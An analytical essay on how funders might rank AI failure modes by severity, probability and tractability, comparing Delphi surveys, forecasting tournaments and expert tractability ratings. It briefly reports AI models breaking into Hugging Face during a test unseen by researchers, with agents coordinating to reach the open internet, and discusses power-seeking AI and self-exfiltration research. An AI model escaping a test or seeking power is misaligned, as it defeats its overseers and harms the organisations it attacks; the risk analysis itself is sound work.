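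Researchers who rate past incidents have the opposite problem. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a similar rubric to score reports of individual failures. According to its website, this misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. A funder who compared the two sets of scores would find some risks rated much worse in the forecasts than in the incident scores, partly because only the forecasts add up small losses.

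Another panellist asked what the harm should be compared with. Doctors estimate kidney function with statistical formulas, and some of these overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The panellist estimated that this causes perhaps dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. Counting all of those deaths could overstate the harm, because the alternative may be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover, and some of them might have missed out on a transplant anyway. The survey's question didn't specify which comparison to make. The same panellist wondered whether the profits some companies make from a biased system should offset the losses of others.

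### Harms without a natural unit

The ten columns come from the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023). They wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, after its staff had spent a year classifying about 100 AI incidents. The framework separates *tangible* harms, such as injury and financial loss, which an outsider can observe and verify, from *intangible* ones, such as damage to privacy or democratic norms, which usually can't be observed directly. Hoffmann and Frase left measuring severity for later work, noting that it was especially hard for intangible harms.

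*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate incident reports on a scale derived from CSET's categories, with severity levels added. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attached measurable criteria to such a scale. Saeri and colleagues adapted their rubric from CSET's framework and Mylius's scale.

CSET's experience is a reason to distrust the columns for intangible harms. Its staff agreed most about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened at all. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI-controlled camera, which was meant to follow the ball, kept following a referee's bald head. Some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress. When Hoffmann and Frase applied their framework to a public database of incidents, they stopped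 trying to separate intangible harms that had occurred from those that might occur, because the line was unclear and the reports often lacked the detail to draw it. The Delphi panel had a harder job, because it had to forecast such harms over five years and sort them into five levels.

The rubric's treatment of democratic norms shows how arbitrary the rows can be. Election interference is on level 2, beside a financial loss of $10,000 to $1 million and below a single death. An authoritarian takeover is on level 4, the same level as a $100 million loss, though few people would trade a country's democracy for that amount. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that rows may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong beside 100 million deaths rather than 1 million, in which case the rubric understates its severity by a factor of 100 relative to physical harm.

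*Privacy* harm can at least be measured by the number of people whose data leaks. But a leak of a million people's email addresses gets the same count as a leak of a million people's psychiatric records. At their upper limits, the level 3 entries for privacy and physical harm equate about 10,000 breached records with one casualty, which may be far too few if the records are email addresses and too many if they are psychiatric records.

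The rubric had no column for the *welfare of AI systems*, some of which might be able to suffer. The instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which many found difficult. One panellist was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that otherwise AI developers might at once cause far more suffering than all factory farming in history. A 1-in-a-million probability of catastrophe raises the mean severity by 0.000004 points, so the score would be negligible even if the harm were a billion times worse than any other on the list. Another panellist worried more about people making bad decisions because they wrongly believed that AI systems could suffer, so the two were rating different harms under the same name. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and cautioned that its low ratings don't mean it is unimportant. They add that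 the study probably undercounts harm to animals for the same reason.

A harm that has no category in a rubric scores zero, so choosing the categories is a judgement about what matters. MIT has since expanded the Incident Tracker from ten kinds of harm to 13, adding psychological harm, *epistemic harm* (damage to people's knowledge) and child sexual exploitation. If a chatbot drove a user to despair without injuring them, that harm would have no obvious place in the Delphi rubric but would have one in the newer scale.

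### Expected harm, the worst case or extinction

A better rubric would not settle which outcomes a ranking should count, because people disagree about values as well as facts. A hypothetical example with three risks illustrates this.

| Risk over five years | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical software already in use | 100% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
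| AI-assisted epidemic | 2% | 5 million | 100,000 |
| Human extinction | 0.001% | 8 billion | 80,000 |

A ranking by expected harm puts the epidemic first. This is the conventional approach in risk management. According to Saeri and colleagues, under the international standard ISO 31000, organisations should prioritise risks by impact weighted by likelihood and divide their efforts in proportion. Some panellists reasoned in the same way, including one who chose their main concerns by combining a risk's likelihood of materialising by 2030 with the harm it could do. This approach takes every outcome into account, but it relies on probabilities that may be little more than guesses. If the probability of extinction in the example were 0.01% instead of 0.001%, extinction would account for 800,000 expected deaths and rank first, yet nobody can use past data to tell these two probabilities apart.

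A ranking by the worst case puts extinction first, then the epidemic, then the software. The US Department of Defense's severity categories also use the worst case. For AI, one panellist argued instead for considering whether society can correct its mistakes. They left out probable harms such as privacy breaches because they expected regulation and technical safeguards to deal with them. They chose risks that might be irreversible, including dangerous capabilities, which they thought would be impossible to contain after spreading.

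This is a strong argument for giving irreversible harms extra weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring probability. Almost any risk could lead to disaster in some way. In the Delphi study, all 24 risks had more than a 5% probability of catastrophe, so they would all tie if ranked only by their worst case on the study's scale. Criticality analysis avoids this by including frequency. Saeri and colleagues suggest using the worst case to set a limit instead of a ranking. They argue that under many frameworks for governing risk, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable, regardless of the other risks. The argument is more convincing for a million deaths than for a $100 billion loss spread over five years.

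A ranking by extinction risk alone gives the epidemic and the software no weight. 80,000 Hours has used the reduction in extinction risk as one measure of a problem's scale. The argument for such measures is that survivors can rebuild after any other disaster, whereas extinction also prevents all future lives. In the example, counting just ten future generations of 8 billion people would raise the expected loss from extinction to 880,000 lives, well above that from the epidemic. For anyone who accepts this calculation, ranking by expected harm also puts extinction first. The disagreement is then about how much future lives count, and whether to trust a very small probability when multiplied by a very large number.

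Ranking harms only by whether they cause extinction also treats an epidemic that kills 5 million people as equivalent to no epidemic. A funder could defend this if others were already paying for work on epidemics, but that argument is about neglectedness, not severity. The Delphi ratings can't support such a ranking anyway, because their catastrophic level includes both extinction and much smaller disasters.

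### How much weight for present harms?

Some panellists argued that harms already happening should come first. One named biased AI systems, fraud and misinformation as their main concerns. The panellist wrote that biased systems already influence court decisions, medical triage and organ allocation, and that none of these risks depends on "speculative breakthroughs". Another pointed out that discriminatory systems already do serious harm to minority groups, including causing deaths.

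An expected-harm ranking already gives full weight to a certain harm, so it counts the 20,000 deaths from faulty software as 20,000. Ranking them above the epidemic requires a further reason, such as fairness, if the deaths fall on people who are already worse off, or the quality of the evidence. Hoffmann and Frase note that records of actual harm show whether existing safeguards work and can reveal harms that nobody anticipated. A funder who pays for better medical software can count the deaths the next year, while one who pays to prevent extinction may never find out whether the money helped. But Hoffmann and Frase also want records of harms that nearly happened or plausibly could, because these let developers fix a weakness before it hurts anyone.

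The best reply to the case for present harms is that some later harms may have to be prevented now. One panellist, worried about people losing control over their lives to AI systems, thought the worst outcomes might come later but the only chance to prevent them might be in the next five years. Another thought catastrophically bad decisions about the rights of AI systems were reasonably likely in the 2030s, after the survey's period ends. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because experts could still judge from observable trends, and thought a horizon of 10 to 15 years would add a lot of uncertainty without making the results clearly more useful. A five-year horizon is sensible for a survey, but it favours harms that arrive early. A disaster with a 1% probability by 2030 and a 20% probability by 2040 is rated at 1%, even if the research to prevent it takes ten years and has to start now.

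## Likelihood: where the probabilities come from

The earlier example used an invented probability of 2% for the AI-assisted epidemic. A funder ranking real failure modes needs estimates, which usually come from counts of past incidents, experts' judgement, forecasting tournaments, and models that break a failure into steps. Each source tends to produce different kinds of errors.

### Counting recorded incidents

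The simplest method is to count how often a failure has happened and divide by how often it could have happened. If 10,000 companies ran AI agents last year and 100 of them reported losing a database, the yearly likelihood looks like 1% per company.

Suppose that 60,000 companies run agents the next year and 300 report a loss. The count has tripled, but the likelihood has fallen to 0.5%, because exposure grew faster than the count. Changes in reporting habits can also affect the count. If companies reported one loss in ten in the first year and three in ten in the second, there were actually 1,000 losses in each year. An analyst who looked only at the reports would wrongly conclude that losses had tripled.

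Cybercrime has a longer record than most AI harms. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Part of the rise could come from more victims reporting, and the totals cover crime committed with or without AI. The institute asked a panel of AI experts what the figure would be in 2031. The median answer was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is an estimate of what faster progress would add, based on the experts' judgement rather than the FBI's count.

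Some failures that people could once only guess about have now happened. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. These cases provide a starting point for estimating how likely agents are to break out of a test, but calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable tests in which nothing went wrong. The Delphi panel gave its last ratings in November 2025 and the institute's panel finished on 10 June 2026, so neither could consider these cases.

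The absence so far of an AI catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths is weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if such a catastrophe had a 26% probability every year, there would be a 5% chance of going ten years without one. For an AI system that takes control from humanity, or a permanent dictatorship built on AI, there are no past cases to extrapolate from.

### Asking experts

Where there is no record, researchers usually ask people who know the subject. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people is. The question was about the year 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median specialist gave a baseline of 0.3%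 a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

These annual figures need converting before they can be compared with the Delphi study's five-year figures. If the probability stayed the same each year, 0.3% a year would come to about 1.5% over five years, and 1.5% a year to about 7.3%. A funder who copied the annual figures into a five-year ranking would understate the probability of the epidemic by a factor of almost five.

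Expert surveys also depend heavily on who answers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people, either directly or through a colleague's nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general. Because participants rated only their own fields, they may also have been especially worried about the risks they rated.

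Specialists' reasons for entering a field can change the order of a list of risks as well as the overall level of the probability estimates. Suppose two risks are equally probable, but specialists in the first entered the field because they feared the worst, while specialists in the second entered because they enjoy the technical problems. The first risk would score higher, and asking more specialists from the same two fields wouldn't correct the bias.

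### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to be accurate. Many also recruit *superforecasters*, people with a record of good predictions, mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, they discussed their forecasts in teams and explained them in writing, with prizes for good explanations, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute.

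Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters did better if they correctly predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Within each group, the people with the highest scores tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity. The method's main weakness is that it can reward forecasters for sharing their group's mistakes.

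The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in May and June 2026. In September it asked four leading AI models, as *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes. The superforecasters' 2026 figures below come from insider.gr.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2026 | AI experts, 2026 | AI models, 2026 |
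|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.88% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2.4% | 5% | 12.3% |

All the figures are medians. In 2022, the experts' forecast for 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters', and in 2026 it was three times. Most of the narrowing came from the superforecasters, whose figure rose tenfold even though 2030 was four years closer. The two years had different panels, so the change doesn't show that any particular person became more worried.

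The AI models are a new source of probabilities, and one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. They don't settle the disagreement, because their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and a good record on questions that resolve within months doesn't guarantee accuracy on questions about the end of the century.

### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

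Superforecasters may give lower probabilities than experts because they expect AI to advance more slowly. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Timelines therefore explain part of the gap, but most of it comes from disagreement about what advanced AI would do.

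Superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 by more than AI experts did, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' risk estimates somewhat, but a weaker reason to adopt the experts' estimates, since someone can be right about how capable AI becomes and wrong about how much damage it does.

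Discussion may not do much to resolve disagreements about likelihood. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about the risk tried to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. The worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and the discussion barely narrowed the difference.

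Superforecasters are more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. The 2026 panel also forecast the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently think a disaster of this size is likely but doubt that AI failures will grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity.

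Forecasters on the same panel most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The Delphi study had put cyberattacks and weapons in one category, so its ranking couldn't show a difference between the two.

The gap matters less for some decisions than its size suggests. When Hadshar's participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among risks to humanity's survival, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The order changed only in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters put nuclear weapons first as they imagined distributing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. The gap matters much more to a funder choosing between AI catastrophes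 and something like faulty medical software, because that choice depends on the absolute probability.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) argues that governments shouldn't use these probabilities at all. It accepts forecasting in general but objects that no validated model or method produces the estimates for extinction, so they may be guesses that look like measurements. A government that imposes costly rules has to be able to justify them to people who don't share the guess. This is a strong argument against a law that takes effect when a forecast passes 10%, but it applies less to a private funder, who needs less public agreement and has to divide the money somehow. A funder who refuses to estimate the probability of extinction still implicitly treats it as high or low when setting the budget.

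The wording of a survey question can produce the wrong probability, even with a careful panel. In an earlier survey, the institute wanted a forecast of rapid AI progress that it could score later, so it asked what percentage of the panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid. It then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that even a perfect reasoner's answer can differ from the probability they assign to rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, and expects the panel to be unanimous either way, might answer 100% because that is the most likely result. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

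### Is it 21.5% or 0.35%?

The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% probability of catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's AI experts gave all AI catastrophes together 0.35%, and its superforecasters gave them 0.01%. The panel and the tournament participants answered different questions, so the gap between their estimates may not reflect an equally large disagreement about the danger.

A catastrophe in the tournament required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi panel's threshold was 1 million deaths or a large enough harm of another kind. If each tenfold increase in the death toll made a disaster a little over four times less likely, moving the threshold from 1 million to 800 million would lower the panel's 21.5% to the tournament experts' 0.35%. Reaching the superforecasters' 0.01% would take a factor of about 14. Nobody knows the right factor for AI, so the estimates could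 be consistent, but they aren't evidence that the groups agree.

Saeri and colleagues reported means, while the tournament figures are medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. A few very worried experts can raise a mean a lot, though this would matter less on a panel whose members mostly agreed.

Taking one risk's probability from the Delphi study and another's from the tournament would be a mistake, since the first risk would rank higher largely because of its source. Comparing two risks within one study is safer because at least the threshold and the respondents' instructions are the same.

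### Breaking a failure into steps

An analyst can estimate the probability of each step that leads to a failure instead of asking for a single probability. An *event tree* traces what might happen after an initial event, while a *fault tree* traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

Suppose that criminals attack a hospital's network 20 times a year. One attack in ten gets in. The hospital's monitoring misses 30% of the break-ins, and in 20% of break-ins the backups fail. If these are independent, the yearly number of attacks in which the hospital loses its records for good is

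20 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12

or about one every eight years. Now suppose that AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the share that get in from 10% to 15%:

40 × 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36

That is about one loss every three years. The hospital can check these numbers separately, by counting break-ins in its logs and trying to restore a backup. It couldn't do this if an expert had only given the estimate "once in three years".

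Carlsmith's estimate of the danger from power-seeking AI, which Hadshar sets out, uses the same method where almost nothing can be counted. It concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation. Carlsmith gave four steps, each assuming the ones before it, for the period up to 2070:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
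| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, with a very large effect, such as over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |

The product is 13.5%, which Hadshar gives as about 14%. Someone who finds every step two-thirds as likely as Carlsmith did gets 2.7%, so modest disagreements at each step multiply into a fivefold difference. The chain does at least show where the disagreement lies. But it covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out, for example, a terrorist who uses an obedient AI system to design a virus, and leaving out routes makes the total too low. Splitting a route into many steps can also make the total too low if the analyst forgets that later steps are more likely once earlier ones have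 happened.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* tries to standardise this kind of analysis. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of sequences of events that damage a reactor's core. They can diagram a plant's pumps, valves and circuits and combine the failure rates of these parts. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways missing from any diagram, such as by satisfying its objective in an unexpected way.

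The framework therefore has assessors start from aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, and trace how these could lead to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. When there is little data, broad bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 13.5%. But they allow only a rough ranking, because two risks in the same band could differ almost tenfold. If an analyst multiplied four such bands, the top of the resulting range would be 10,000 times the bottom.

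### When failures share a cause

The hospital calculation assumed that monitoring and backups fail independently. But an intruder who steals an administrator's password might switch off both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once.

Suppose monitoring still misses 30% of break-ins and backups still fail in 20%, but the backups fail only when monitoring has failed too. Both safeguards then fail in 20% of break-ins instead of 6%. With two successful break-ins a year, the expected number of permanent losses rises from 0.12 to 0.4, although neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own.

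When an analyst asks whether at least one of several disasters will happen, dependence has the opposite effect. In the Delphi study, 18 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. If each had exactly 10% and they were independent, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that the experts consider at least one catastrophe highly likely, because the outcomes are probably correlated. In the extreme case, if all 18 percentages described the same disaster, the probability of any catastrophe would be only 10%.

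A more realistic case lies between the two. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI advances so fast that each risk has a 42% probability of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of slower progress, in which each has a 2% probability. Every risk still has a 10% probability overall, but because the catastrophes cluster in the fast scenario, the chance of at least one falls to about 44%. A funder can learn very little about the total danger by adding up the entries on a risk list unless someone has also estimated how the risks are connected.

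A simple precaution is to ask forecasters separately for the total probability. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' medians for catastrophes by 2100 were 4% for nuclear weapons, 2.13% for AI, 1.8% for natural and engineered diseases, and 0.05% for natural disasters that humans don't cause. These add up to about 8%, and their separate forecast for a catastrophe from any source was 9.05%. The two figures are close enough to suggest that the superforecasters weren't counting the same disaster many times, though this is only a rough check because medians don't have to add up.

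The 2026 panel found it harder to separate AI from other causes of catastrophe. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others saw nuclear war or a pandemic as large risks independent of AI. A nuclear war that starts after an AI system misreads a radar signal could be counted as an AI catastrophe, a nuclear one, or both.

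### How much prevention does a probability assume?

A probability is of little use for setting priorities unless readers know how much preventive work the forecaster assumed. Suppose a failure has a 10% probability if nobody does any more research and 1% if researchers do the work expected of them. A funder who sees only the 1% may drop the problem as unlikely. If other funders do the same, the research doesn't happen and the probability goes back to 10%.

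The second set of ratings in the Delphi study assumed that companies and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under this assumption, the estimated probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. Competition then ranked below environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). A funder who expects such efforts would therefore rank these risks differently from one who expects nothing to change.

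The instructions didn't specify what the efforts would be, because Saeri and colleagues thought a figure such as a percentage of national income would mean little to the experts. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another an international treaty, so some of the difference between two risks may come from the policies the experts had in mind.

Tournament forecasts usually take into account whatever prevention the forecasters expect. In 2026, some panellists gave low probabilities of a global catastrophe because they thought smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first. Those forecasts are sensible, but they depend on the rules being written, so they shouldn't reassure the people who would have to write them.

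The pace of AI progress affects these probabilities as much as prevention does. The median expert on the 2026 panel put the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. By 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. A smaller change in pace also raised the four AI models' estimates. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

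Readers can easily mistake conditional forecasts like these for estimates of a decision's effects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election, where people who ask what will happen to the economy if one party wins usually want to know what the victory would cause.

Forecasts about safety spending could mislead a funder in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe. Governments have a 90% chance of doubling their spending if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is safe. Doubling halves the probability of catastrophe either way, from 20% to 10% if AI is dangerous and from 1% to 0.5% if it is safe. A perfectly accurate forecaster would then report a 7.1% probability of catastrophe if spending doubles and 1.5% if it doesn't. Doubling would seem to make catastrophe almost five times as likely,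 because governments are more likely to do it when AI is dangerous. It would be better to ask forecasters to suppose that a coin toss decides the spending, since the result wouldn't depend on how dangerous AI is.

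## Tractability: how much an extra sum of money would achieve

Tractability measures what the extra money itself would change. Imagining that a coin toss decides whether the money is spent isolates this effect. An estimate of tractability is of little use without a stated increase in resources and a stated period. An expert can at least estimate what share of the harm from AI agents another $5 million would remove within two years, whereas nobody can say much about whether "more money" would make the agents safer.

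Some people state the increase in spending as a sum of money and others as a proportion of existing spending. In the earlier sandbox example, existing spending was $20 million a year, and another $5 million removed a tenth of the harm. 80,000 Hours asks what a doubling would achieve. The extra $5 million is about a third of a doubling, so if every doubling removes an equal share of the harm, one doubling would remove about 31%. A funder who compared the 10% for sandboxes with another area's figure for a doubling would underrate sandboxes by a factor of about three.

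### Ease, complete success and readiness for use

Tractability is how much a project would achieve with extra money, which is different from how easy the project is. A small team could write a glossary of AI security terms in a few weeks, but it might prevent almost no harm. Hardware that stops thieves from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is difficult to build. It would still be a tractable project for a funder with $50 million if that sum removed half the risk of theft.

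Tractability also differs from the probability of solving the whole problem. A project with a 5% chance of permanently ending a failure mode, and otherwise no effect, removes 5% of the harm in expectation. A monitoring tool that has no chance of ending the failure mode but is certain to stop one case in five removes 20%.

A research result reduces no harm until someone uses it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and others, notes that problems with distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost can delay or prevent the adoption of existing fixes. Suppose $10 million pays for a fix that removes 40% of the harm at any company that installs it. If the harm is spread evenly across all companies and a quarter of them install the fix, the money removes 10% of the total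 harm. Extra money for a tool also achieves nothing if everyone who needs it already has it.

### What would $10 million do in two years?

O'Brien and colleagues asked experts directly about tractability. They describe their survey as the first to put numbers on expert judgement across a comprehensive list of technical research areas. To build the list, they started from a published overview of open problems with language models, consulted about 15 experts and ran a pilot. The final list had 105 areas in 20 categories. It covered technical work on AI models or their immediate surroundings and excluded governance and policy.

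They then invited 515 researchers, most of them lead authors of papers that served as examples of the areas. Between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, 53 responded, about one in ten. Each chose the categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They could also answer "I don't know" or skip an area.

The statement on importance was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The statement on tractability was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two mean ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. These five areas scored highest, with the number of raters in brackets.

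| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
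| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The statement on importance assumes that people implement the solutions, while the one on tractability covers only advancements. A respondent could therefore strongly agree with both about an area whose results companies would ignore. The word "measurable" may also favour some areas over others. Nine of the 15 most promising areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring, where progress is relatively easy to measure. But somebody still has to act on the test results, because finding a dangerous ability in a model doesn't remove it.

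The ratings also don't measure how much of a problem the money would solve. Two respondents may both strongly agree even though one expects $10 million to solve a tenth of the problem and the other expects it to solve half.

Of the 31 respondents who prioritised preparing for dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. This supports the high tractability ratings, though some of these respondents may hope to receive the grants. A respondent who assessed the top-ranked area worried that faster progress in abilities with both harmless and dangerous uses could offset the area's safety benefits. If so, a grant could produce excellent research but reduce the risk by much less than the score suggests.

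### An order that depends on three people

The respondents made 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per area, but the number varied widely, and one area had 16 raters. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either scale, but some of the remaining scores are still sensitive to a single rating. The top-ranked area had only three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of those raters had answered 3, the mean would have been 4.33 and the promise 4.33 × 4.25 = 18.4, which would have put the area sixth. The same change by one of the nine people who rated the importance of agent oversight would have moved that area only from fourth to fifth.

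The published list of the 15 most promising areas also includes two that don't meet the stated rule for selection. O'Brien and colleagues write that they kept only areas with a mean of at least 4 on both scales, but research on safety when several agents interact scores 3.86 for tractability, and research on how language models reason scores 3.50. The research on reasoning also appears in their list of areas that are important but hard. Applying the rule would leave 13 areas, and a funder who wants results from $10 million should probably use that shorter list.

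All but one of the 53 respondents gave some area at least 4 on both scales. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal that there are good opportunities to fund. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because most researchers would probably say the same about their own specialism. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check for this bias, since the responses were anonymous, and advise readers to treat the results as directional.

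The ratings are also getting old. O'Brien and colleagues submitted their paper on 27 May 2025, and its online record shows no later version. The version that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML has "safety" instead of "reliability" in its title but reports the same 53 experts and 105 areas. By the time O'Brien and colleagues published, new reasoning models had already raised problems that the list didn't cover, and respondents had suggested 16 more research directions.

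### Important areas that $10 million would not shift

Several areas scored high on importance and low on tractability, mostly in the security of AI systems and the computers that run them.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
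| Weight security and key management | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |

Access control determines who can use a model and what they can do with it. Supply-chain integrity means making sure nobody has tampered with the software, data or hardware that goes into the model. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data and model weights even while a computer is working on them.

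A score of 2.75 could mean that money would not help or that $10 million is too little, and O'Brien and colleagues favour the second explanation. They recommend dangerous-capability tests, oversight tools and work on multi-agent systems to funders who want an effect within two years for less than $10 million. For the security areas, they propose coordinated programmes that cost more and last two to five years, and they suggest that governments are best placed to fund them.

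This is plausible, but respondents rated only one sum, so the scores can't confirm it. Suppose $10 million would remove 1% of the risk that someone steals a model's weights, while $200 million would remove 40%. The larger sum would remove 2% for every $10 million, twice as much as the smaller one. An expert who considered only $10 million would be right to disagree with the statement, and the area would drop down the ranking even though it offers good value to a government that can spend $200 million. Asking about the two sums separately would have revealed the difference.

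The low scores may also hide disagreement. Three topics in hardware and infrastructure security were among the ten areas where respondents disagreed most. When respondents are divided, a funder could pay for a small trial before committing to a large programme.

### Security priorities by importance and by effort

Gekker and colleagues separated importance from cost-effectiveness in their July 2026 agenda. They interviewed five specialists to help draw up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added to the list, merged duplicates and scored the projects' importance. Seven other experts judged how difficult each project would be to carry out, and the research team looked up how much work was already under way. The team then calculated cost-effectiveness, a measure of importance relative to the effort required and the attention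 an area already gets.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Hub for AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Playbooks for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
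| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Models of how AI could attack its host systems |

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the ten most important areas and the ten most cost-effective ones. Only risk management for agents and sharing information about incidents are on both lists. The national deterrence strategy ranks first for importance but isn't among the ten most cost-effective areas, and the resource hub isn't among the ten most important. According to the paper, the most cost-effective priorities are shared foundations that the field lacks, while many of the most important ones are among the hardest to execute because they need government action, large institutions or deep technical research.

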